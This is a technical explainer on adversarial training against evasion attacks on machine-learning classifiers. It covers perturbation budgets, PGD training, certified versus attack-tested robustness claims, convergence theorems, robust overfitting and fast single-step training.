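# Adversarial training against evasion attacks: what its variants guarantee and how to audit them

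## Evasion attacks and the four kinds of robustness claim

Adversarial training is a family of methods for training machine learning models to withstand evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. Ordinary training adjusts a model until it does well on a set of examples. Adversarial training also searches for altered versions of those examples on which the model does badly, or computes a limit on how badly it could do on them, and adjusts the model accordingly. Some variants lead to proofs about the finished model's robustness, but the best-known one does not, even though people often describe adversarial training as a route to provable robustness. Knowing that a model was "adversarially trained" is therefore not enough to tell what has been established about it.

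### Two attacks, and what sets them apart from poisoning

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and computed a small change to each. The altered pictures looked the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich. Over 64 such images, the typical change to a pixel was about 0.65% of the pixel range. The changes worked because an optimisation procedure had chosen them for that network. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

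Evasion attacks also work on inputs other than images. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain structural keywords occur in a file. An attacker cannot easily remove keywords without breaking the file, but can add as many as needed by appending a new version to it, so the attack only added keywords. One detector was a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past it. An attacker without the detector itself could work out what to add almost as well by using a copy trained on 100 sample files.

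The standard vocabulary comes from AI 100-2, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. Here the term means, slightly more narrowly, an input altered within stated limits that the model misclassifies. The taxonomy sorts attacks by when they happen. Evasion attacks happen at deployment, after the model is trained, while poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker controls some of the data, the labels, the code or the model's parameters. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by adding innocent words to a message, or poison it by planting spam full of innocent words in its training data, so that it starts to block legitimate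 mail.

Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input. Adversarial training defends against evasion. A proof that small pixel changes cannot alter a prediction does not cover a trigger patch that changes a few pixels by a large amount.

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers, by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, on getting spam past linear filters. In 2013 the PDF and ostrich papers independently arrived at the technique of following the gradient, the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, the first group wanted to defeat security software, while the second wanted to see what deep networks had learned and expected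 the computed changes to be conspicuous. The second group named adversarial examples, and papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credit it with observing them first. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then found a way to compute an attack in a single gradient step, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which most later work starts from.

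### What the attacker may do

Every robustness claim is relative to a perturbation set, the set of all changes we assume the attacker can make. For the PDF detectors, the attacker could add up to a fixed number of keywords but remove none. For images, the set usually contains all changes up to a maximum size, called the budget and written ε.

The attacker's change to an input can be written as a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, δ₂, …), one for each number in the input, and its size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps in the usual encoding. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes this as the standard setting for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ =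 √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). An ℓ2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can spread across many entries or concentrate in a few. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

Researchers choose small norm limits largely for convenience. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that people agree that all images within a small enough distance of a given image show the same thing, but the full region that deserves the same label is larger and has no simple shape. Real attackers need not stay near the original. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers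 had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. Proven robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 would not have guaranteed resistance to these attacks.

The threat model is the perturbation set together with what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attacks, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns more.

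### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters a given model's prediction on a given input.

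Suppose a hypothetical CIFAR-10 classifier, tested on 10,000 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 54%, a robust accuracy of 38% and a certified accuracy of 34%. It misclassifies 4,600 images without any attack, and the attack causes it to misclassify another 1,600. For 3,400 images, there is a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. For the remaining 400, both the attack and the proof method failed, so it is unknown whether an adversarial example exists. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 34% and 38%. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better proof method can raise the lower one, even if the model doesn't change.

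### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as an optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model, θ its adjustable weights, x an input, y its correct label, and S the perturbation set. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the source the data come from. The aim is to choose the weights that make the average loss as small as possible when an opponent may first replace each input with the allowed version that has the highest loss. The search for that version is the inner maximisation, and adjusting the weights is the outer minimisation.

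A small value of this objective would guarantee a low success rate for the attacker. With the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label), a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct label has a probability of at most one half. So if the average worst-case loss is 0.1, the attacker can succeed on at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of inputs.

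Nobody can compute the objective for a realistic network. The average is over all the data the source could produce, but a developer has only a finite sample. The maximum is over every point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A search such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls each one back inside the budget, finds an input with high loss, but perhaps not the highest. Mądry and colleagues concede that no one can be certain a given attack has found the maximum. Attack-based training can therefore understate the worst case. Certified training avoids this by replacing the maximum with a computed upper bound on the loss.

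### The case where the maximum is exact

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the classifier computes a score w · x, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The input x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) has the true label "positive", and its score is

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each of the three numbers by up to ε and wants the lowest possible score. Each number contributes to the score separately, so the attacker does best by moving each one by ε against the sign of its weight, which means lowering the first and third and raising the second. The score falls by 2ε + 1ε + 0.5ε, so the lowest score any allowed change can produce is 0.6 − 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁.

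At ε = 0.1, the worst input is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which has a score of 0.25, so the label doesn't change. At ε = 0.2, it is (0.1, 0.3, 0.0), which has a score of −0.1, so the label flips. The boundary is at ε = 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171. Below that budget, the calculation is a certificate because it covers every allowed change, not just those someone tried. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best move is directly opposite to w, which lowers the score by ε√5.25, so the label stays the same up to about ε = 0.262.

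Training on the worst case is no harder here. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss on a positive example is log(1 + e^(−score)). Replacing the score with its worst value raises the loss in the example from 0.44 to 0.58 at ε = 0.1, and to 0.74 at ε = 0.2. Training that lowers these worst-case losses minimises the exact inner maximum, and it has to do so by raising the score or shrinking the absolute values of the weights.

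The same arithmetic explains why small changes can have such a large effect. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Random noise shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case change raised the error rate to 99%.

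They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions, but that explanation has not held up well. Many networks are piecewise linear, and if the explanation were right, an input and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. For a deep network, then, a single gradient step only approximates the worst change, and the certificate that followed directly for the linear classifier has to be derived separately.

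### Four kinds of claim

Because the objective itself is out of reach, people who call a model robust are reporting one of four other things. The invented classifier can illustrate all four.

| Kind of claim | Sample sentence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "We trained the network for 160 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, using certified training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255." | Evidence that the run used different code, data or settings |
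| Attack-tested | "Under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network classifies 38% of the 10,000 test images correctly." | A repeat of that attack on those images with a clearly different result |
| Certified | "For these 3,400 test images, no change within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 makes the network wrong." | One change within the budget, to one of those images, that does |
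| Population | "With 95% confidence, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can make the network fail on at most 68% of images from the source of the test set." | A fresh sample from that source with a failure rate too far above 68% to be chance |

A procedure claim is a claim about how a model was trained. Adversarial examples are not evidence for or against it, because a developer can follow a recipe exactly and still end up with a fragile model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on single-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits, and it still misclassified 17.9% of such examples, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training. Neither rate could have been predicted from the recipe alone. Auditors can check a procedure claim by examining records and rerunning the training. How much the weights alone can help is a separate question.

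Attack-tested claims are the most common kind and the easiest to read too much into. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single adversarial example cannot falsify such a claim, because the reported figure already allows for failures (6,200 of them in the invented case). Even a stronger attack that cut robust accuracy to 35% would leave the sample sentence true, though it would show that 38% had been a poor estimate of the worst case. But if the developer omits the name of the attack and writes only "38% robust accuracy at 8/255", a reader will take the claim to cover all attacks, and the stronger attack would refute it.

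Such estimates have misled people from the beginning. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear PDF detector with the most aggressive evasion they could devise. It succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed the detector's robustness to its nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear detectors, and gradient attacks designed for nonlinear ones soon succeeded. The gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues also gave misleading results at first. Neural networks seemed much more robust to it than support vector machines, because their output was nearly flat around many malicious files and so gave the search no direction. Once the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often. This is an early case of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients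 are a poor guide for the attack. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that testing gives a lower bound on how many inputs fail, whereas security requires an upper bound.

A certified claim supplies that upper limit for the inputs it lists. It is also the most open to refutation of the four, because one counterexample disproves it. The counterexample must be a change within the budget to one of the 3,400 certified images. An adversarial example for any of the other 6,600 does not refute the claim. Bugs in verification software can also undermine a certificate. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Such a bug does not make the claim false, but it removes the reason to believe it until someone repeats the proof with a sound tool.

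Certificates for 3,400 images do not cover the next image a user submits. That requires a population claim, and the sample sentence for it can be derived from the certified one. Of the 10,000 test images, 66% have no certificate. If the test images are a random sample from the source, and nobody used them to train or select the model, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows with 95% confidence that this figure understates the rate for the whole source by at most √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. So the attacker can succeed on at most 67.2% of images from the source, which the sentence rounds up to 68%. Statistical learning theory can also give such bounds from the training data, without a separate test set, but Goodfellow and Papernot note that they are often too conservative for engineers to use. Both kinds of bound apply only to images from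 the source, so they may not hold for images the deployed model receives from another camera or another country.

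## Training on the worst inputs an attack can find

Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a realistic network, so attack-based training runs a search and trains on the worst input it finds. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as the predominant defence against adversarial examples. The standard version, which Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, searches with PGD.

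### The algorithm

The developer chooses an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and a number of search steps k. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples, each an input x with its correct label y.
2. For each example, pick a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take k search steps. In each one, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, move every entry of δ by α in the direction that raises the loss, and set any entry that has gone past ε or −ε back to that limit.
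4. Compute the loss on the altered inputs x + δ, with the original labels, and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights to lower it.

In symbols, each search step is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

The search uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as in the attack on the linear classifier. PGD treats the network as roughly linear over the short distance α and then computes a new gradient, whereas the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues treats it as linear over the whole budget. The clipping is the "projection" in PGD's name. With an ℓ2 budget, the search instead steps along the gradient itself and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

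Each search step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. An update with k search steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, which multiplies the computation by about eight, and 40 on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this training raised their larger network's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. MNIST is much easier. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, an online tutorial with working code, ten passes over the MNIST training data cut the error rate under PGD from 71% to 2.8%, at a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, which the tutorial describes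 as a peculiarity of MNIST.

### Why the update uses the gradient at the worst input

Training is meant to lower the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max over δ of g(θ, δ), where g(θ, δ) is the loss on x + δ for a network with weights θ. Step 4 treats δ as fixed, although a change in the weights can also change which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

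∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

δ* already maximizes the loss, so a tiny shift in it has no first-order effect and can be ignored.

The linear classifier from the previous section provides a check. It had weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and input x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), and at ε = 0.1 the worst input was (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). With that input fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input itself, (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). Differentiating the exact worst-case score, w · x − 0.1‖w‖₁, with respect to the weights gives (0.3 − 0.1, 0.1 + 0.1, 0.2 − 0.1), which is the same vector.

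The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the weights. Most networks break this assumption because they contain ReLU units, which compute relu(z) = max(0, z), a function with a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will in practice never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks. Both versions need a δ that attains the global maximum, but PGD may stop at a local one.

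A different problem arises when several changes to an input tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any exact maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, whatever the step size. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises this loss and concluded that moving against the gradient must lower it, but when there is a tie, both directions can raise it.

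For example, suppose two altered versions of an image have losses 1 + 2a + b and 1 − 2a + b, where the weights a and b are both currently zero, so the two tie at a loss of 1. The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 against it gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.1, which lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, from 1 to 1.3. The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 against that lowers both losses to 0.9.

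The proposed remedy collects several adversarial examples for each input and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, it made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* says that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard update therefore rests mainly on experimental results, such as those of Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

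### Choosing the settings

The budget should come from the threat model, since it states what the attacker can do. A network trained at one budget does at least as well against smaller budgets, but its protection can end abruptly above the training budget. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that value. Budgets of 0.5 or more are too large to make sense on this scale, because an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that shows only that the paper's single-step attack was weak.

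The network also has to be large enough. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training made them accurate. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Training with too few search steps can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples, its test accuracy was 95.1% under the single-step attack, 90.3% on unaltered images and 0.0% under PGD. The network had adapted to the narrow range of changes that the single-step attack produces.

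Beyond a certain point, extra steps add little robustness. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with between 10 and 40 steps of size ε/6 and got nearly the same robustness each time. With 20 steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 worked best. As a rule of thumb, kα should be at least 2ε, so that the search can get from one limit of the budget to the other. The CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues fall slightly short, because 7 steps of 2 pixel values cover 14 of the 16 between the limits.

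The quality of the search matters most late in training. Wang and colleagues measured it by how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear around the point that the search had reached:

c = ε‖∇‖₁ − δ · ∇

Here ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. A value of zero means the search has converged. Training runs that ended with values closer to zero produced more robust networks. Early in training, though, a thorough search was unnecessary and could reduce robustness. Using single-step examples for the first 20 of 120 passes over the data made the final network more robust than using PGD throughout.

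Training normally uses one random start per example. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several, because each example comes up again in the next pass with a new start. Leaving out the random start is riskier because, according to the tutorial, the network can then learn a loss that is nearly flat at the training inputs but steep right next to them, which is a form of gradient masking. Restarts matter more when testing a finished network, because there is no next pass. The MNIST network's robust accuracy was 93.2% under 40 attack steps from one start, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

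### A search that misses the worst input

A network with a single input can show how the search fails. Suppose the attacker can change the input by up to ε = 1, and the network's margin (the correct label's score minus the other label's) depends on the change δ as follows:

m(δ) = 0.7 − δ + 2·relu(δ − 0.5) − 3.6·relu(−0.5 − δ)

The network is right when the margin is positive. The graph consists of straight lines between these points:

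| Change δ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m(δ) | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An attacker who starts at δ = 0 and takes steps of 0.1 moves right, because the margin falls in that direction. After five steps the search is at δ = 0.5, where the margin is 0.2. The next step raises the margin to 0.3 and the one after that goes back, so the search never gets below 0.2, however many steps it takes. The network is wrong at δ = −1, where the margin is −0.1, but to get there from 0 the search would first have to climb to a margin of 1.2 at δ = −0.5.

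With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), the search reports 0.60, but the true worst case is 0.74. A misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so the reported loss is consistent with there being no adversarial example, although one exists. The loss recorded during attack-based training is always a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the same examples, so a low value does not show that the model is robust, though a high value does show a real weakness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

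Random starts help here. A quarter of the interval lies to the left of −0.5, and any start there leads to δ = −1, so ten random starts miss the adversarial example only about 6% of the time. The odds get much worse with more inputs. Suppose a network's margin is the sum of ten copies of this function, one for each of ten inputs. The total margin is negative only if at least seven of the ten searches end at −1, which happens for about one random start in 285. Reaching the worst point requires all ten to end at −1, which happens for about one start in a million.

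Real networks might be easier to search. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse inputs than PGD does. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. In the ten-input network, 100,000 starts would miss the worst point about nine times out of ten.

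A failed search also misdirects the weight update. In the one-input network, the coefficient 3.6 causes the adversarial example, and reducing it to below 3.4 would make the margin at δ = −1 positive. But at δ = 0.5 the term containing this coefficient is zero, so the coefficient's gradient is also zero and training leaves it unchanged. Training also shrinks the coefficient of −δ, because that raises the margin at 0.5, but this lowers the margin at −1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a more extreme case, in which a wrong solution to the inner problem makes the whole gradient zero and training stops.

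Mądry and colleagues reply that Danskin's theorem still applies if the attacker is restricted to a region where the local maximum is also the overall maximum. In this example, the region could be δ from −0.5 to 1. The update is then correct for an attacker who never tries values below −0.5, but a real attacker can try them.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Several papers prove that versions of this procedure converge. Wang and colleagues showed that after enough updates, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights becomes small on average, apart from an error that depends on how precisely the search solves the inner problem. When the gradient is small, small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss much, but the loss could still be high.

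The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input, so that it has a single peak within the budget, which PGD with suitable steps will find. The one-input network violates this assumption because its loss has separate peaks at δ = 0.5 and δ = −1, and Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in real networks. The theorem therefore excludes the failure that matters most in practice, in which PGD stops at a lower peak and misses a higher one.

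Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, dropped that assumption but required very wide networks. For a fully connected ReLU network, they proved that at some point in training the loss under the training attack comes within any chosen tolerance of the lowest worst-case loss that weights near the random starting point can achieve. For two-layer networks with smooth units, they also showed that this lowest worst-case loss can be close to zero if a robust classifier exists within a related family of functions.

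These results hold for any attack that maps each input to a point within the budget, but they concern only the loss under that attack. If the attack leaves every input unchanged, the procedure is ordinary training, and the theorem shows only that ordinary training fits its data. For the one-input network, a low loss at δ = 0.5 would satisfy the theorem's conclusion even if the loss at δ = −1 were high. Gao and colleagues list protection against other attacks as an open question.

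The required width is also far greater than that of real networks. It grows with the square of the number of inputs and the sixteenth power of the number of layers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the first factor alone gives about 9.4 million units in every layer, before constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify. In such wide networks, which theorists describe as being in the neural tangent kernel regime, the weights hardly move from their starting values and the output is almost linear in the weights. The argument that a robust classifier exists near the starting point requires a width that can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem that *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) set out to overcome. The convergence result applies only to the training examples.

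Gao and colleagues also proved that robustness needs more capacity. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family that can fit any labels on n points needs a VC dimension of about n, up to a logarithmic factor. To also give the same label throughout a ball around each point in d-dimensional space, it needs a VC dimension of at least on the order of nd. This result is consistent with the finding that small networks fail under PGD training. It does not give the network size needed for a particular dataset, because real labels are far from arbitrary.

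Mianjy and Arora later removed the condition on width. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* proves how many iterations adversarial training needs for two-layer networks of any width, from any starting point. They change the loss that the attack maximises so that they can prove the attack's search converges. They also assume that a linear boundary can separate the classes, which isn't true of photographs of ten kinds of object. Where the assumption holds, one could instead train a linear classifier, for which the inner maximum can be computed exactly.

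### From training inputs to new ones

Even a perfect search during training would establish robustness only on the training inputs, and robustness can be much lower on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted PGD on essentially all its training images but on only 47% of test images. On MNIST, the gap between training and test images was small, with robust accuracy of around 90%.

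They explained the difference with a simple model of the data. There are two classes, and each input is a list of d numbers. The average input of one class is a vector whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the average of the other class is its negative. Each input is its class average plus random noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4) in each entry. In this model, using a single example as the weights of a linear classifier gives an error rate of at most 1%, but robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε needs about ε²√d examples.

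The arithmetic for linear classifiers explains this figure. If the weights are a single example, most of each weight is noise of size σ. For a new input, the useful parts add up to a score of about d, while most of the noise cancels. But an attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is about εσd because absolute values don't cancel. The attack succeeds once εσ exceeds about 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier becomes robust when n reaches about ε²σ², which is ε²√d.

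Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error rate of nearly one half, which is as bad as always giving the same answer. This lower bound applies to certified training as much as to PGD, but it depends heavily on the kind of data. In another data model, where every number in the input is either −1 or +1, rounding the inputs first removes the need for extra examples. MNIST images are mostly black or white, which may be why the robustness gap there is small. The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble when training real networks on small datasets, but it doesn't estimate how many images CIFAR-10 would need or bound any particular network's error.

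In ordinary learning, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works for any family with a finite VC dimension, given enough examples. The robust version of this rule, which counts errors on the worst inputs an attack can find, can fail. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 from which no method can be guaranteed to pick a robust member, however many training examples are available, even when a perfectly robust member exists.

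In the basic version of the construction, every classifier labels a chosen set of unaltered inputs correctly, but each makes its own mistakes inside the perturbation sets of some of those inputs. Robust training error measures only the mistakes near the training examples, so it gives no information about those near other inputs. Adversarial training would have this problem even if its search and optimisation were perfect.

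Montasser and colleagues also proved that every family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the method may return a classifier from outside the family, although the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. This result doesn't cover PGD training, which chooses a network from a fixed family. The negative result rules out a general argument that low robust training error implies low robust error on new inputs, but it doesn't show that PGD training will fail, because it concerns a purpose-built family and the worst possible data source.

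### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling while robust accuracy on test images got worse. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely makes a network worse on new inputs.

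Rice and colleagues found the effect in four image datasets. The table converts their error rates under PGD into robust accuracy:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (large photo collection) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

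The discovery changed how researchers judged newer methods, because much of the apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training. TRADES, a variant with a different loss, had seemed a clear advance, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point and got 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

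Choosing the best version by its results on the test images, as in those comparisons, makes the reported figure slightly too favourable. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that did best on those. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version chosen on the test images. Training to the end with penalties on large weights or standard ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined afterwards.

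Only additional data clearly helped. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the smaller network's peak robust accuracy to 59.8%. Accuracy still fluctuated so much late in training that early stopping was necessary. The benefit of more data agrees with the theoretical result of Schmidt and colleagues. Zimmerli and colleagues later reported that adversarial training benefits substantially from larger training sets, especially when they contain high-quality synthetic images.

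Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list it among the defects of the min-max objective itself, in which the attacker and the defender compete over a single loss. A developer can limit its effect by checking robust accuracy on held-out images throughout training and keeping the version that scores highest.

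A procedure claim is therefore incomplete if it gives only the budget, step size and number of steps. It should also state which version of the network the developer kept and which images they used to choose it. On ImageNet, two versions from the same training run differed by almost 23 percentage points in robust accuracy. If the developer used the test images to choose the version, the simple sampling bound behind a population claim no longer applies.

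## Variants that change the attack or the loss

Each update in standard PGD training takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training, and the resulting network usually has lower clean accuracy. Some variants are meant to reduce either the computation or the accuracy loss, and others widen the perturbation set or add training data. None of them produces a certificate, because they all still train on inputs found by a search, so the evidence for each variant comes from attacks on the trained network.

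### Single-step training and its collapse

The cheapest variant replaces the k search steps with one. Mądry and colleagues had found that plain single-step training fails against PGD, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work with a small change. They pick a random starting change η, with every entry between −ε and ε, and then take a single step of size α = 1.25ε:

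δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x + η), y)), −ε, ε)

Each update takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training this way took 12 minutes on one graphics card and gave a robust accuracy of 46.1% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Training the same network with 7-step PGD took 69 minutes and gave 50.7%.

The paper is best known for a larger speed-up. Single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 83 hours for the original code of Mądry and colleagues. Most of that speed-up came from a smaller network, lower numerical precision and a faster learning-rate schedule. When Wong and colleagues made the same changes to 7-step PGD, it reached the same accuracy in 17 minutes.

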